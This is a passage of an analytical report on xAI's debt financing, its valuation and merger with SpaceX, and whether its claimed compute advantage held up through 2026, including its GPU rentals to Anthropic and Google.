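In return, the interest rate fell. X's loan from 2022 and xAI's floating-rate loan had cost 6.5 and 7.25 percentage points above a standard market rate. The bridge loan costs between 0.75 and 1.75 points above that rate, depending on SpaceX's credit rating. It falls due in September 2027, and SpaceX can extend it to March 2028. SpaceX must also put the proceeds of its public offering toward repayment within six months of receiving them.

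xAI could not have borrowed on these terms alone. The bridge loan limits SpaceX's net debt to 3.75 times its annual earnings before interest, taxes and depreciation, and the AI segment's adjusted earnings were negative. Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, made the loan possible. The segment that contains it had an adjusted profit of $7.2 billion in 2025.

### The $40 billion financing of October 2026

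SpaceX then used its stronger credit to buy chips on a much larger scale. In early October 2026, it was reportedly preparing to borrow $40 billion. *SpaceX looks to $40 billion debt raise to buy chips* (Hoffman, 2026) described the company as stuck between mature technology giants such as Google and Meta and startups such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The 2025 accounts support this description. Unlike a typical startup, SpaceX had a profitable business, but Starlink's segment earned only about half of what the AI segment used up.

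On 25 October Musk announced that SpaceX had "closed $40B of debt for GPUs". He credited the company's investment-grade status and its revenue from Starlink and rocket launches, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX Closed $40 Billion in GPU Debt Financing* (2026). He also called the debt "primarily callable", which normally means the borrower may repay it early. SpaceX could then refinance if interest rates fell or its credit improved, unlike X and xAI, which had been locked in.

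24/7 Wall St.'s *SpaceX lands $40 billion GPU lease* (2026), relaying a post on X, describes the deal as a master finance lease with an entity that Apollo manages. That is consistent with Musk's description, because a finance lease also appears on the balance sheet as an obligation to pay. The deal resembles the Valor leases, for which Apollo had already arranged financing. SpaceX did not announce the lease's interest rate or length, so its cost cannot yet be compared with that of the Valor leases.

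SpaceX's $40 billion debt financing will not add to the chips xAI has in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX closes $40 billion debt financing for GPUs* reports that the GPUs should arrive in the first half of 2027. It also reports that SpaceX faces up to $40 billion of additional capital spending in the fourth quarter of 2026, more than three times what its AI segment spent in all of 2025.

At Epoch AI's estimated cost for Colossus 2, the $40 billion financing would pay for about 1.2 million H100 equivalents, more than xAI claimed to have in January. The real number could be higher, because the lease covers GPUs and related equipment rather than whole data centers, and newer chips may deliver more computing per dollar.

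## Relating the compute to the $230 billion valuation

Most coverage valued xAI at $230 billion, which was its value before the Series E money came in, and about $250 billion with that money included. xAI published neither figure. At replacement cost, a million H100 equivalents would have been worth about 14% of the $230 billion, and the 554,000 that were probably running were worth about 8%. Investors were therefore paying mostly for something other than chips, and xAI's revenue was far too small to explain the price.

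### Where the figure comes from

The Wall Street Journal first reported the $230 billion valuation on 18 November 2025, in a story on the terms that Musk's wealth manager had shown investors. A week later, a CNBC story reposted as Newsio's *Musk's xAI to close $15 billion funding round in December* (2025) called it a pre-money valuation, which excludes the cash raised in the round. On those terms, xAI would have been worth $245 billion after raising the planned $15 billion, and $250 billion after raising $20 billion.

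Accounts of the completed round give different valuations. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's xAI closes 20 billion dollar funding round* suggests the valuation had likely passed $230 billion. The financial news site Parameter gives $250 billion. Sacra's *xAI*, a profile by a firm that researches private companies, says the round closed at $230 billion. All three can be right if Sacra's figure excludes the $20 billion raised and Parameter's includes it.

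The share records SpaceX filed support this reading. In the merger, SpaceX issued 443.4 million shares to xAI's owners at 0.1433 SpaceX shares for each xAI share, so those owners must have held about 3,094 million xAI shares. SpaceX also paid $2.9 billion in cash, enough for another 39 million xAI shares at $75.46 each.

That makes 3,133 million shares, including the Series E. At the Series E price of $75.46, they were worth $236 billion, which is more than $230 billion, so the $230 billion valuation cannot have included the new money. Adding the xAI stock that SpaceX held and the stock due to Tesla brings the total to about $243 billion. Staff options and unvested shares could plausibly account for the remaining $7 billion needed to reach $250 billion.

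The $250 billion figure, like any such valuation, applies the price of the newest shares to the whole company. Series E investors bought only about 8% of xAI, and their shares, unlike common stock, came with a right to their money back in a sale. The method therefore somewhat overstates what the common stock was worth.

xAI also set the price before it made the claim about a million H100 equivalents. CNBC reported that investors had to settle their allocations by 25 November, and two-thirds of the money had arrived by the end of the year. The announcement of 6 January cannot have persuaded those investors, although xAI may have given them similar figures in private.

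### From $113 billion to $230 billion

When xAI took over X in March 2025, Musk valued the combined company at $113 billion. The November valuation, less than eight months later, was about twice that. The share prices in the filings rose by almost the same factor, from $36.56 in the Series D to $75.46 in the Series E. Investors in the Series C of December 2024 had paid $21.65 a share.

The $200 billion valuation that Bloomberg reported in September 2025 would have meant a price of about $66 per share, but the records show no series of xAI stock at that price. The investors who agreed to buy in September probably paid the later, higher price, unless the reported valuation was only approximate.

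Between March and December 2025, xAI's running capacity in Memphis grew from 200,000 to about 554,000 H100 equivalents. Revenue in SpaceX's AI segment, which includes X in both years, grew only about 23%, from $2.6 billion in 2024 to $3.2 billion in 2025. Sacra's profile lists growth of 3,730% for 2025, but that figure compares xAI alone in 2024 with xAI and X together in 2025.

The rise in xAI's valuation tracked its computing capacity more closely than its sales. This does not show that the chips caused the rise, because investors were paying more for AI companies in general. Anthropic's valuation, for example, went from about $60 billion to about $350 billion during the same year.

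Some of the buyers also had a reason to welcome a high price. Valor, Fidelity, the Qatar Investment Authority and MGX already owned Series C shares, and a new round at $75.46 a share let them value those shares at 3.5 times what they had paid. But they were also putting new cash into the company at that price, which limited this incentive.

### The price per dollar of revenue

A $230 billion valuation is about 72 times the AI segment's 2025 revenue, and a $250 billion valuation is 78 times. According to Quartz, a share sale in October 2025 valued OpenAI, one of xAI's two closest rivals, at $500 billion, and investments by Microsoft and Nvidia in November valued the other, Anthropic, at about $350 billion.

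OpenAI and Anthropic usually report annualized revenue, which is a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in November 2025 that the company would end the year above $20 billion. Anthropic said in October that its figure was close to $7 billion.

| Company | Valuation | Revenue | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $500 billion, October 2025 | $20 billion, annualized, end of 2025 | 25 |
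| Anthropic | $350 billion, November 2025 | $7 billion, annualized, October 2025 | 50 |
| xAI with X | $230 billion, November 2025 | $3.2 billion, full year 2025 | 72 |
| xAI without X | $197 billion, assuming $33 billion for X | $0.5 billion, annualized, end of 2025 | about 390 |

Using annualized revenue for xAI would hardly change its position. The segment took in $0.8 billion in the first quarter of 2026, or $3.2 billion at an annual rate. Sacra's estimate of $3.8 billion for the end of 2025 would lower the multiple to 60. OpenAI's revenue figure is for a date two or three months after its October share sale, so its multiple at the time of the sale was somewhat higher than 25.

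The last row is a rougher estimate but the fairer comparison, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not own a social network with advertising revenue. It subtracts from the valuation the $33 billion at which xAI bought X, a price Musk set while controlling both companies. The revenue is Sacra's estimate for xAI's own products. Internal documents obtained by Bloomberg showed $107 million for the third quarter of 2025, which suggests a similar amount. Sacra says that figure also covers X, but this cannot be right, since advertising alone brought the segment $1.8 billion that year.

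Investors normally accept a high multiple when they expect revenue to grow quickly. A Series E investor who wanted a return of 15% a year for five years would need xAI's value to grow from $250 billion to $500 billion. If the market then valued the company at ten times its revenue, it would need revenue of $50 billion, about 16 times its 2025 revenue. Issuing more shares in the meantime would raise both requirements.

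### The price per chip

Epoch AI's estimates imply a cost of $33,000 per H100 equivalent. At that price, a million would cost $33 billion, or 14% of the $230 billion valuation, and the 554,000 that were probably running would cost $18 billion, or 8%. Both percentages overstate how much of the valuation the chips account for, because they price used chips as new and ignore the debt xAI took on to buy equipment, which it would have to repay before shareholders received anything.

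The disputed half of the claim was therefore worth at most about $15 billion, or 6% of the valuation. An investor who had believed the claim, and then learned that xAI had little more than half a million equivalents, would have had only a small reason to lower the price because of the hardware. The reason would have been stronger if the investor had used the number to judge how fast xAI could build or whether to trust its other statements.

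The $230 billion valuation works out to $415,000 for each H100 equivalent in operation, nearly 13 times its cost. If xAI had a million in operation, the figure would be $230,000, or seven times the cost. To justify the valuation in either case, xAI would have to earn far more than an ordinary return on the purchase price of its chips, or own other very valuable assets.

### What the rest had to rest on

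Subtracting $18 billion for computing capacity and $33 billion for X from the $230 billion valuation leaves about $179 billion. None of that remainder corresponds to an asset with a known price, so it had to reflect expectations, some of which outsiders can now compare with events.

xAI's next model was its most direct route to higher revenue. Sacra reports that Grok 4.1, released in November 2025, ranked first in LMArena, a public ranking in which users compare answers from different models. This result came in the month xAI set the round's price, and it showed investors that the company could compete on quality. Grok 4.1 did not bring in revenue comparable to OpenAI's, and its planned successor, Grok 5, had still not appeared a year later.

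SpaceX argues in its prospectus that X's constant supply of new posts sets Grok apart from competing models. Sacra's *Why SpaceX acquired xAI* describes business uses for the posts, such as measuring public opinion about a brand or helping traders react to news. X also sells outside developers a real-time stream of posts, so the advantage depends partly on what those contracts allow. Sacra's profile also lists the reliance on X as a risk, because privacy concerns in Europe have already led to limits on the use of X's data. By Sacra's figures, X's revenue fell from $5.1 billion in 2021 to $2.7 billion in 2024.

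The first clusters at the two Colossus sites came online in 122 and 91 days, which SpaceX compares with an industry benchmark of about two years for a 100-megawatt data center. The comparison exaggerates xAI's lead because the benchmark is for building on empty land, whereas xAI moved into existing industrial buildings. xAI was still faster, which mattered because it had started years after its rivals. But speed is worth most when the chips are earning money, and the AI segment's losses increased as it grew.

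xAI needed large new investments every few months, and Musk could seek them from people and companies that had made money with him before. SpaceX had bought xAI stock in the Series D. Investors could reasonably expect Musk to find money for xAI even if investors with no ties to him refused, which lowered the risk of losing everything.

A merger with a profitable company would have been the surest form of such support. Reports of a deal with SpaceX emerged only in late January, according to Fortune (2026), two months after xAI had set the price. There is no public evidence that Series E investors knew of the deal when they agreed to buy. Some were well placed to guess, especially Valor, whose founder sits on SpaceX's board.

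### The case for the price and the case against it

The Series E investors have said little publicly about the price. xAI presented computing capacity as the attraction, writing in January that Nvidia and Cisco were supporting its "buildout of the largest GPU clusters in the world". But both companies sell equipment for such clusters, so they had a reason to invest that Fidelity and Baron did not.

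SpaceX, first a shareholder in xAI and then its buyer, gave a longer explanation. In its prospectus, it says that X supplies data and users, Colossus supplies computing capacity, and Grok improves X in turn. On the day of the merger, Musk gave another reason, quoted by Fortune. He said power plants on Earth cannot meet AI's demand for electricity, "even in the near term", so SpaceX would launch data centers into orbit, where they could run on nearly constant sunlight. If that worked, xAI's value would come from being the first large customer for computing in space. Fortune called the idea largely theoretical.

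Bloomberg Law set out the sceptics' case two days after the merger. It said xAI had debts and low revenue, much of it from Musk's other businesses, and faced well-funded rivals and growing scrutiny from regulators over the sexualized images that Grok had spread.

The filings do not support that last point for the segment as a whole. Tesla paid xAI and X about $6 million in 2025, out of segment revenue of $3.2 billion. The point may hold for xAI's AI products alone, because xAI received a share of X's subscription income and sold services to SpaceX's Starlink. If so, its independent revenue was even smaller than the half a billion dollars a year that Sacra estimates.

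xAI compares less favorably with OpenAI and Anthropic on spending than on revenue. Sacra estimates that OpenAI was burning about $10 billion in cash a year and Anthropic $5.2 billion. xAI and X together burned about $14 billion in 2025, before interest, with less than a quarter of OpenAI's annualized revenue. Investors could regard this as the cost of catching up, in which case the valuation depended on xAI doing so.

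The trouble over Grok's images grew as the round closed. California's attorney general opened an investigation and demanded in January 2026 that xAI stop, and regulators in Europe and Asia also looked into the matter. Fines alone would hardly have affected the valuation, since the European Commission's €120 million fine in December 2025, for unrelated failings at X, was less than 0.1% of it. Orders restricting Grok in large markets, or advertisers leaving X, could have cost much more.

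Quartz reported in November 2025 that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, was among those comparing the prices of technology companies with the dot-com bubble. If those prices were inflated, OpenAI and Anthropic were poor yardsticks for xAI, because their multiples could be too high even if they were lower than 72.

### The merger as a price test

On 2 February 2026 SpaceX bought xAI in a deal that valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). KSL's *SpaceX acquires xAI in record-setting deal*, a Reuters story, called it the largest takeover on record, ahead of Vodafone's $203 billion purchase of Mannesmann in 2000. The price appears to support the $230 billion valuation that investors had accepted in the funding round four weeks earlier.

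But the deal did not set a new price for xAI. It reused the Series E price, both for the cash offered to staff and for the exchange ratio reported by Wang (2026), in *Exclusive-SpaceX, xAI set share exchange ratio at 0.1433, source says*:

$75.46 per xAI share ÷ $526.59 per SpaceX share = 0.1433

The price of a SpaceX share was $526.59, which Fortune mistakenly gave as the value of an xAI share. The $250 billion that SpaceX used in the merger was the Series E valuation with the new money included.

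A share exchange is also weaker evidence of value than a cash purchase, because only the ratio between the two prices matters. If the companies had valued SpaceX at $2 trillion and xAI at $500 billion, xAI's owners would still have received 0.1433 SpaceX shares for each of theirs, and a fifth of the combined company. The $250 billion valuation of xAI is therefore only as reliable as the $1 trillion valuation of SpaceX.

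SpaceX's most recent valuation before the merger was lower, at $800 billion in an insider share sale, KSL reports. At that valuation, xAI's owners would have received about 24% of the combined company instead of 20%. Raising SpaceX's valuation by a quarter while leaving xAI's unchanged therefore favoured SpaceX's existing shareholders, which counts against the suspicion that the merger was only a rescue of xAI's investors.

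When two unrelated companies merge, each side negotiates for a better exchange ratio, and the result reflects what both were willing to accept. Musk controlled both companies in this merger. Someone who owned the same percentage of each would have neither gained nor lost from any ratio, so Musk had less reason than an ordinary buyer to resist a high price for xAI. He also had other reasons to want the deal, including xAI's need for money. *xAI Blasts Off*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists more funding for AI research first among the merger's effects.

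Musk's control also meant that SpaceX did not have to record xAI at $250 billion. In an ordinary takeover, the buyer records the acquired business at the price it paid. SpaceX treated the merger as a deal between companies under common control, and accounting rules require such companies to combine their existing book values. At the end of March 2026, SpaceX reported total assets of $102 billion, including the rocket business, Starlink, X and xAI.

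The most solid part of the deal is the $2.9 billion that SpaceX paid in cash, at $75.46 a share. But this was only about 1% of xAI's supposed value, and Musk also controlled SpaceX. The $19.4 billion that Series E investors paid is better evidence of that value, since most of it came from investors outside Musk's companies.

The merger valued both businesses at similar multiples of revenue. SpaceX's rockets and satellites had revenue of $15.5 billion in 2025, according to a table by the venture investor Tunguz, so its $1 trillion valuation was about 65 times revenue, compared with 78 for xAI. But Starlink's segment earned an operating profit of 39 cents per dollar of revenue, while the AI segment lost about two dollars.

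### What Series E investors have now

Public trading gave Series E investors a price that Musk did not set. After SpaceX's five-for-one stock split in May 2026, one former xAI share equals 0.7165 current SpaceX shares. A Series E investor breaks even when SpaceX trades at $105.32.

SpaceX set the offering price at $135 (*Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Pricing of Initial Public Offering*, 2026). The later prices in the table come from two EconoTimes articles, *SpaceX Class A Shares Decline 12.25% Over 30 Days to Nov. 27* (2026) and *SPCX Pares Premarket Gain to 1.51% After Reaching $137.17* (2026). The second article's figures for early trading on 7 December imply a closing price of about $132 on the previous Friday.

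| Date | SpaceX share | Value of one Series E share | Change from $75.46 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2026, merger | $105.32 | $75.46 | 0% |
| 11 June 2026, offering price | $135.00 | $96.73 | +28% |
| 28 October 2026 | $145.23 | $104.06 | +38% |
| 27 November 2026 | $127.44 | $91.31 | +21% |
| 4 December 2026 | about $132 | about $95 | +25% |

If HUMAIN, the Saudi company that put $3 billion into the Series E, had kept all its shares, they would have been worth about $3.8 billion on 4 December. Staff who took the cash in February gave up the same gain. Investors who bought SpaceX shares at the offering price were down about 2%.

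Existing shareholders could not realize these gains for months because they had agreed not to sell immediately after the offering. SpaceX released their shares in stages, beginning after its first quarterly results. The standard 180-day restriction ends on 8 December 2026, but some large holders must wait until 2027 to sell.

The gain is also weak evidence of xAI's value, because nobody can buy xAI separately. The merger valued the combined company at $1.25 trillion, and the offering price valued it at about $1.69 trillion before new money. A Series E holder would have had the same $96.73 per share whether investors thought xAI had doubled in value or thought it was worthless and the rockets and satellites were worth the full $1.69 trillion.

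Morningstar valued SpaceX, including xAI, at $780 billion at the time of the offering, according to Tech Times' *SpaceX IPO Opens at $135 on Nasdaq* (2026). This was less than half the valuation implied by the offering price, and less than SpaceX's valuation without xAI in the merger. At the prospectus's share count, $780 billion is about $60 per SpaceX share, or $43 for each Series E share, which had cost $75.46.

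## Testing the claim of a "decisive compute advantage" against 2026

In January 2026, xAI claimed a "decisive compute advantage" and described its Colossus machines as the largest AI supercomputers in the world. At the time, Amazon was running a larger site for Anthropic, and several rivals had more total capacity. Colossus 2 became the largest known AI data center in June, but by then SpaceX had agreed to rent nearly half of its GPUs in Memphis to Anthropic.

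### The largest single site

From September 2024 until June 2025, Colossus 1 was the largest AI data center tracked by Epoch AI. Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, then overtook it. The size of the largest site has doubled about every seven months since Colossus 1 opened, so no site has stayed the largest for long.

| Site | Owner | User at the end of 2025 | H100 equivalents, end of 2025 | H100 equivalents, June 2026 |
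|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | Amazon | Anthropic | 470,000 | 820,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 370,000 | 740,000 |
| Colossus 2 | xAI | xAI | 278,000 | 1,112,000 |
| Colossus 1 | xAI | xAI | 276,000 | 276,000 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | OpenAI | 250,000 | 510,000 |
| Prometheus | Meta | Meta | 92,000 to 410,000 | 760,000 |

Prometheus is given as a range because Epoch AI's estimates for October and mid-January differ. At the end of 2025, New Carlisle led Colossus 2 by a factor of 1.7, which is more than Epoch AI's usual error. Atlanta led Colossus 2 by a factor of only 1.3, so that ranking is less certain.

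xAI could still have called one of its sites the largest by choosing a different measure. New Carlisle runs on Amazon's own Trainium chips, which are not GPUs. Atlanta's 370,000 equivalents correspond to about 146,000 Blackwell GPUs, whereas Colossus 1 had 230,000 GPUs, most of them older and slower. Colossus 1 therefore probably had more GPUs than any other site, even though it ranked behind several in computing capacity.

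Counting in FP4, the 4-bit format most favorable to Blackwell chips, would have put Colossus 2 ahead of New Carlisle but still behind Atlanta. It doubles Colossus 2 to 556,000 H100 equivalents and Atlanta to about 740,000.

xAI could also have meant the largest *training* cluster. Operators often divide a data center among many jobs and users, so a smaller site with all its chips on one network might support a larger training run. Outsiders can't easily test this, because satellite images do not show how the chips inside a building are connected. Or xAI could have counted both Colossus sites as one machine, with 554,000 equivalents. That would have beaten New Carlisle, but only if the two sites could work together.

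SpaceX's prospectus is worded more carefully. SpaceX says it owns what it "believe[s]" to be the largest AI training clusters, and it dates its achievement of the "largest coherent supercomputer" to 2026, whereas the January announcement was about the end of 2025.

Colossus 2 took the lead when its capacity doubled between early April and mid-June. It probably still had the most computing capacity in November, although Epoch AI then ranked New Carlisle slightly higher by IT power, at 1,037 megawatts against 946. Colossus 2's Blackwell chips do more computing per watt than the Amazon chips at New Carlisle. At the computing capacity per megawatt that Epoch AI projects for the finished New Carlisle site, 1,037 megawatts would support roughly 920,000 H100 equivalents, compared with 1.11 million at Colossus 2. If Musk's September figures are right and Colossus 2 has 550,000 GPUs, it leads in both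 power and computing capacity.

### The most capacity for one developer

A developer can spread its work over many sites, so the largest data center may not belong to the developer with the most computing power. Adding up Epoch AI's site estimates by user gives a rough comparison of developers. Some of the June figures were projections when Epoch AI published them.

| Developer | H100 equivalents, end of 2025 | H100 equivalents, June 2026 |
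|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Microsoft | 0.98 million | 2.1 million |
| Google | 0.94 million | 1.8 million |
| Anthropic, without Colossus | 0.70 million | 1.3 million |
| xAI, including chips rented to others | 0.55 million | 1.4 million |
| Meta | 0.26 million | 1.5 million |

These totals are incomplete because Epoch AI concentrates on large sites that opened in 2024 or later. Most of the older and smaller sites probably belong to companies such as Google, Microsoft and Meta. The totals also include computing that developers don't use for their own AI models, since Google and Microsoft serve cloud customers. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was the only listed user of about 400,000 of the equivalents in its row and shared the other 580,000 with Microsoft, so it may have had less computing of its own than xAI.

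Even with one million H100 equivalents, xAI would have been only about level with Google, and with OpenAI and Microsoft combined. More generous ways of counting would not have helped its claim much, because they also raise rivals' totals. In FP4, for example, the Blackwell chips in Atlanta and Abilene would raise the total for OpenAI and Microsoft from 0.98 million to about 1.6 million. xAI was a large developer by this measure and had caught up quickly for a company founded in 2023, but it did not have a decisive compute advantage.

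### Renting the chips to Anthropic and Google

In May 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, agreed to take more than 300 megawatts of capacity at Colossus 1, according to Verdict. Later that month SpaceX disclosed an expanded deal, under which Anthropic would get about 325,000 Nvidia GPUs across both Colossus sites and pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a lower fee for the first two months. The total is nearly $45 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026).

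The price per GPU follows from those terms:

$1.25 billion ÷ 325,000 GPUs = $3,846 per GPU per month

With about 730 hours in a month, that is $5.27 per hour. The fee also pays for the processors, storage and networking that go with the GPUs.

Google signed a similar agreement in early June, a week before SpaceX went public. Asianet Newsable reports that Google pays $920 million a month for about 110,000 GPUs, or $8,364 per GPU. That is more than twice what Anthropic pays per GPU, but Anthropic's GPUs include the roughly 200,000 older Hopper chips at Colossus 1. If all of Google's GPUs are Blackwell, Google pays about $3,300 a month per H100 equivalent and Anthropic about $2,400.

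Anthropic then rented much more. According to its prospectus, filed in November, the two companies signed and amended several agreements between May and October, worth up to $120.5 billion in total. IT之家's *马斯克承认AI研发落后对手* ("Musk admits AI development lags behind rivals", 2026) gives these figures in a Chinese account of a New York Times report.

| Agreement | Monthly fee | Runs until | When either side can end it |
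|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2026 | $1.25 billion | May 2029 | On 90 days' notice after the first three months |
| Anthropic, as amended by October | about $3.1 billion after full delivery, expected in December 2026 | 2029 | On 90 days' notice after initial periods ending in January and March 2027 |
| Google, June 2026 | $920 million from October 2026 | June 2029 | On 90 days' notice after 31 December 2026 |

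The notice terms make the headline totals much less certain. Under the May agreement, Anthropic could have left after about six months and paid less than $7.5 billion of the $45 billion. The amended agreements secure the larger payments only into the second quarter of 2027. Google called its deal short-term and said it needed the capacity as a bridge while demand for its products surged.

SpaceX's agreement with Cursor, an AI coding assistant made by Anysphere, had a different purpose. In April SpaceX agreed to supply Cursor with GPU capacity and work with it on improving models, including Grok. It also obtained an option to buy the company for $60 billion in stock, and would have had to pay $10 billion in fees if it declined. SpaceX completed the purchase in August, according to The Information's *Inside Musk's First Address to Cursor*, so Cursor's computing now counts as SpaceX's own use.

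### How much xAI kept

Anthropic's original 325,000 GPUs probably consisted of all 230,000 at Colossus 1 and about 95,000 at Colossus 2. They amount to roughly 516,000 H100 equivalents. In mid-June, the GPUs made up 49% of xAI's total in Memphis but only 37% of its computing capacity there, because Anthropic got most of the older chips.

xAI was left with about 870,000 equivalents, still well above the 554,000 it was probably running when it announced its advantage. SpaceX's statement that it had enough capacity for its own models is therefore believable for that date. But the deal moved Anthropic from about 1.3 million equivalents to 1.8 million, about the same as Google and twice what xAI had kept.

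The additional capacity that Anthropic ordered is harder to estimate. It adds about $1.85 billion to Anthropic's monthly bill, enough to rent about 480,000 more GPUs at Anthropic's original average price, or 220,000 at Google's. Including Google's 110,000, customers would then hold between 660,000 and 920,000 of the 1.44 million GPUs that Musk planned for the end of 2026, or 46% to 64%. xAI would keep a smaller share if SpaceX missed that target and still delivered everything it had promised. The estimate assumes that all the rented chips are in the Memphis area.

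### Why Colossus 1 was available

On 12 June Bloomberg reported that xAI had run into technical problems when it tried to use Colossus 1 for its own models. 凤凰网科技's *SpaceX对外出租AI算力内幕曝光* (2026), a Chinese account of the rentals, gives the details. SpaceX had planned to train its most advanced models on three data center campuses working together. Colossus 1 is more than ten miles from the other two, and the connection was too slow, partly because of aging network equipment.

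Distance matters because the GPUs in a training run must combine their results before each new step. The ten miles add little delay, since a signal crosses them in about 80 microseconds and a training step usually takes seconds. The amount of data is a bigger problem. A model with 6 trillion parameters, the size of one Musk said was in training, produces about 12 terabytes of updates per step at two bytes per parameter. Engineers can compress the updates or exchange them less often, but a link without enough capacity would leave hundreds of thousands of GPUs waiting.

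The mixture of chips at Colossus 1 made the problem worse. The other campuses use Blackwell chips more uniformly. According to Bloomberg's sources, SpaceX decided that renting out Colossus 1 was worth more than fixing it.

Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, goes further than the evidence in concluding that SpaceX rented out the site because it could not make it work for its own models, rather than because it had surplus capacity. xAI had trained earlier Grok models at Colossus 1, so the site worked on its own. The reported trouble was in connecting it to the other sites. Anthropic could avoid that trouble by using the site separately, and answering users' questions requires far less coordination between chips than training does.

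SpaceX did not respond to Bloomberg's request for comment, according to 卜's article *SpaceX“出租算力之谜”有了解释* on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. SpaceX's prospectus gives a different reason for the rentals, which is that the company can earn money from part of its capacity and take it back for its own projects if necessary. Musk has likewise said that SpaceX might need to reclaim the chips if computing became very scarce. He also said that the company did not need everything it had built, according to WIRED's *SpaceX IPO Filing Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $15 Billion a Year*.

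These explanations are compatible. A site that xAI could not easily connect to its newest clusters was the obvious one to rent out. But the problems at Colossus 1 do not explain why SpaceX also rented about 95,000 GPUs to Anthropic at Colossus 2, which had the newer and more uniform chips.

The network trouble also weakens the January claim. If xAI could not use both sites for one training run, its largest run at the end of 2025 could draw on only about 278,000 H100 equivalents, or at most about 400,000 if Colossus 2 ran every GPU it could then power and cool. The combined total is still a fair measure of how much separate work the two sites could do.

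### Grok 5 and the models released before it

xAI released smaller updates while Grok 5, the main project it had tied its computing to in January, remained unreleased. Grok 4.3 came out in April, and Grok 4.5 entered private testing at SpaceX and Tesla in late June. PYMNTS's *SpaceX Readies Expansion of Grok AI Model* (2026) gave Grok 4.5's public release date as 9 July.

Grok 4.5 has 1.5 trillion parameters, according to IANS's *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla* (2026). It is three times the size of the model then serving users on X, but a quarter of the 6 trillion parameters Musk had announced for Grok 5. xAI also trained it on data from Cursor. Musk said early tests put it close to Anthropic's Claude Opus, and perhaps ahead of it. He promised a new model trained from scratch every month for the rest of the year.

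Musk's assessment soon worsened. On the day SpaceX completed the Cursor purchase in August, he told Cursor's staff that the AI unit had fallen behind its competitors. The same month, he briefly renamed a chat group of several hundred engineers "Sell compute because we can't compete", according to internal messages seen by the New York Times. These comments are strong evidence that xAI had lost the position it held when Grok 4.1 led the LMArena ranking, because Musk had a strong incentive to tell his staff and investors the opposite.

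More people did use Grok, with monthly users of its AI features rising from 89 million at the end of 2025 to 117 million in March 2026. Paying subscribers to Grok's own plans rose from 0.9 million to 1.9 million, although the later figure includes a "Lite" plan that the earlier one does not. This growth brought in little money, as first-quarter revenue in SpaceX's AI segment was only $91 million higher than a year earlier.

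The rentals had a much larger effect. The segment's second-quarter revenue rose to $2.56 billion from $737 million a year earlier, according to Engadget's *SpaceX's first public earnings statement shows the financials of an AI company* (2026). SpaceX attributed the increase mainly to its cloud agreements, even though Anthropic was still paying a reduced fee and Google had not started paying its full fee.

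### Spare capacity or a construction business

The rentals could mean that xAI had built more than it needed, or that building data centers quickly had become a business in itself. Alderson (2026), in *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*, compares the company to a real estate investment trust, which owns buildings and rents them out. He thinks three factors probably contributed to the deals: a wish to make SpaceX look better before its public offering, a shortage of computing capacity, and a real advantage in building data centers.

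The timing supports the first explanation. SpaceX disclosed both deals in the month before it sold shares, and Google, a SpaceX shareholder since 2015, stood to gain from a successful offering. 卜 reports that critics also called the prices too high and the deals a form of circular finance. But Anthropic more than doubled its monthly commitment after the offering, when SpaceX no longer needed the deals to sell its shares. Anthropic also needed the capacity. According to Alderson, it was so short in the spring that it tightened subscribers' usage limits during busy hours.

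Spare capacity explains the original deal with Anthropic fairly well. Musk said xAI did not need all its chips, and Colossus 1 was hard to combine with the newer sites. But it does not explain why, later in the year, Musk made some engineers justify every week why they needed expensive GPUs and warned that people could lose their jobs for wasting them. A company with idle chips would have no reason to ration them so strictly. Udinmwen (2026), in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*, also reports that Musk sidelined Grok Imagine, xAI's image and video generator.

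By then, using a GPU for Grok meant giving up the rent it could earn. At Anthropic's original price, an experiment that occupied 10,000 GPUs for a week would cost SpaceX almost $9 million in lost income. *Musk Admits SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Musk told staff the money each chip earned mattered more than scores on AI tests. xAI had uses for the chips, but its rivals could make more money with them and were willing to pay accordingly.

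xAI's speed in building is the strongest evidence that construction was a real advantage. Colossus 2 added about 556,000 H100 equivalents in the ten weeks to mid-June, according to Epoch AI. Meta's Prometheus, another fast project, added about 320,000 in the three months to mid-January. The dates of satellite images make both periods approximate, but Colossus 2 grew faster than any other site in Epoch AI's table.

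xAI did not set out to be a landlord, however. In January it presented the chips as an advantage for Grok, and the first large rental came four months later. Kitson (2026), in *Musk turns to selling rivals compute as AI efforts stagnate*, calls the result a paradox, since Musk's AI business now earns enormous revenue by supporting the companies it wanted to beat. Udinmwen reports that rentals bring in more than half of SpaceX's revenue. This is plausible, because Anthropic and Google together have owed at least $2.2 billion a month since October, while SpaceX's other segments earned about $1.7 billion a month in the second quarter.

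SpaceX is expanding as if the demand will last. In November it announced plans to spend $74 billion on data centers in Arizona and Texas. At Epoch AI's estimated cost for Colossus 2, Google's rent would pay for the equipment and buildings Google uses in about 10 months, before running expenses. But both customers can leave sooner than that, and both have larger data centers of their own on the way. Epoch AI expects New Carlisle to reach 1.7 million H100 equivalents in 2028, and a Google campus called Goodnight to reach 2 million in October 2027.
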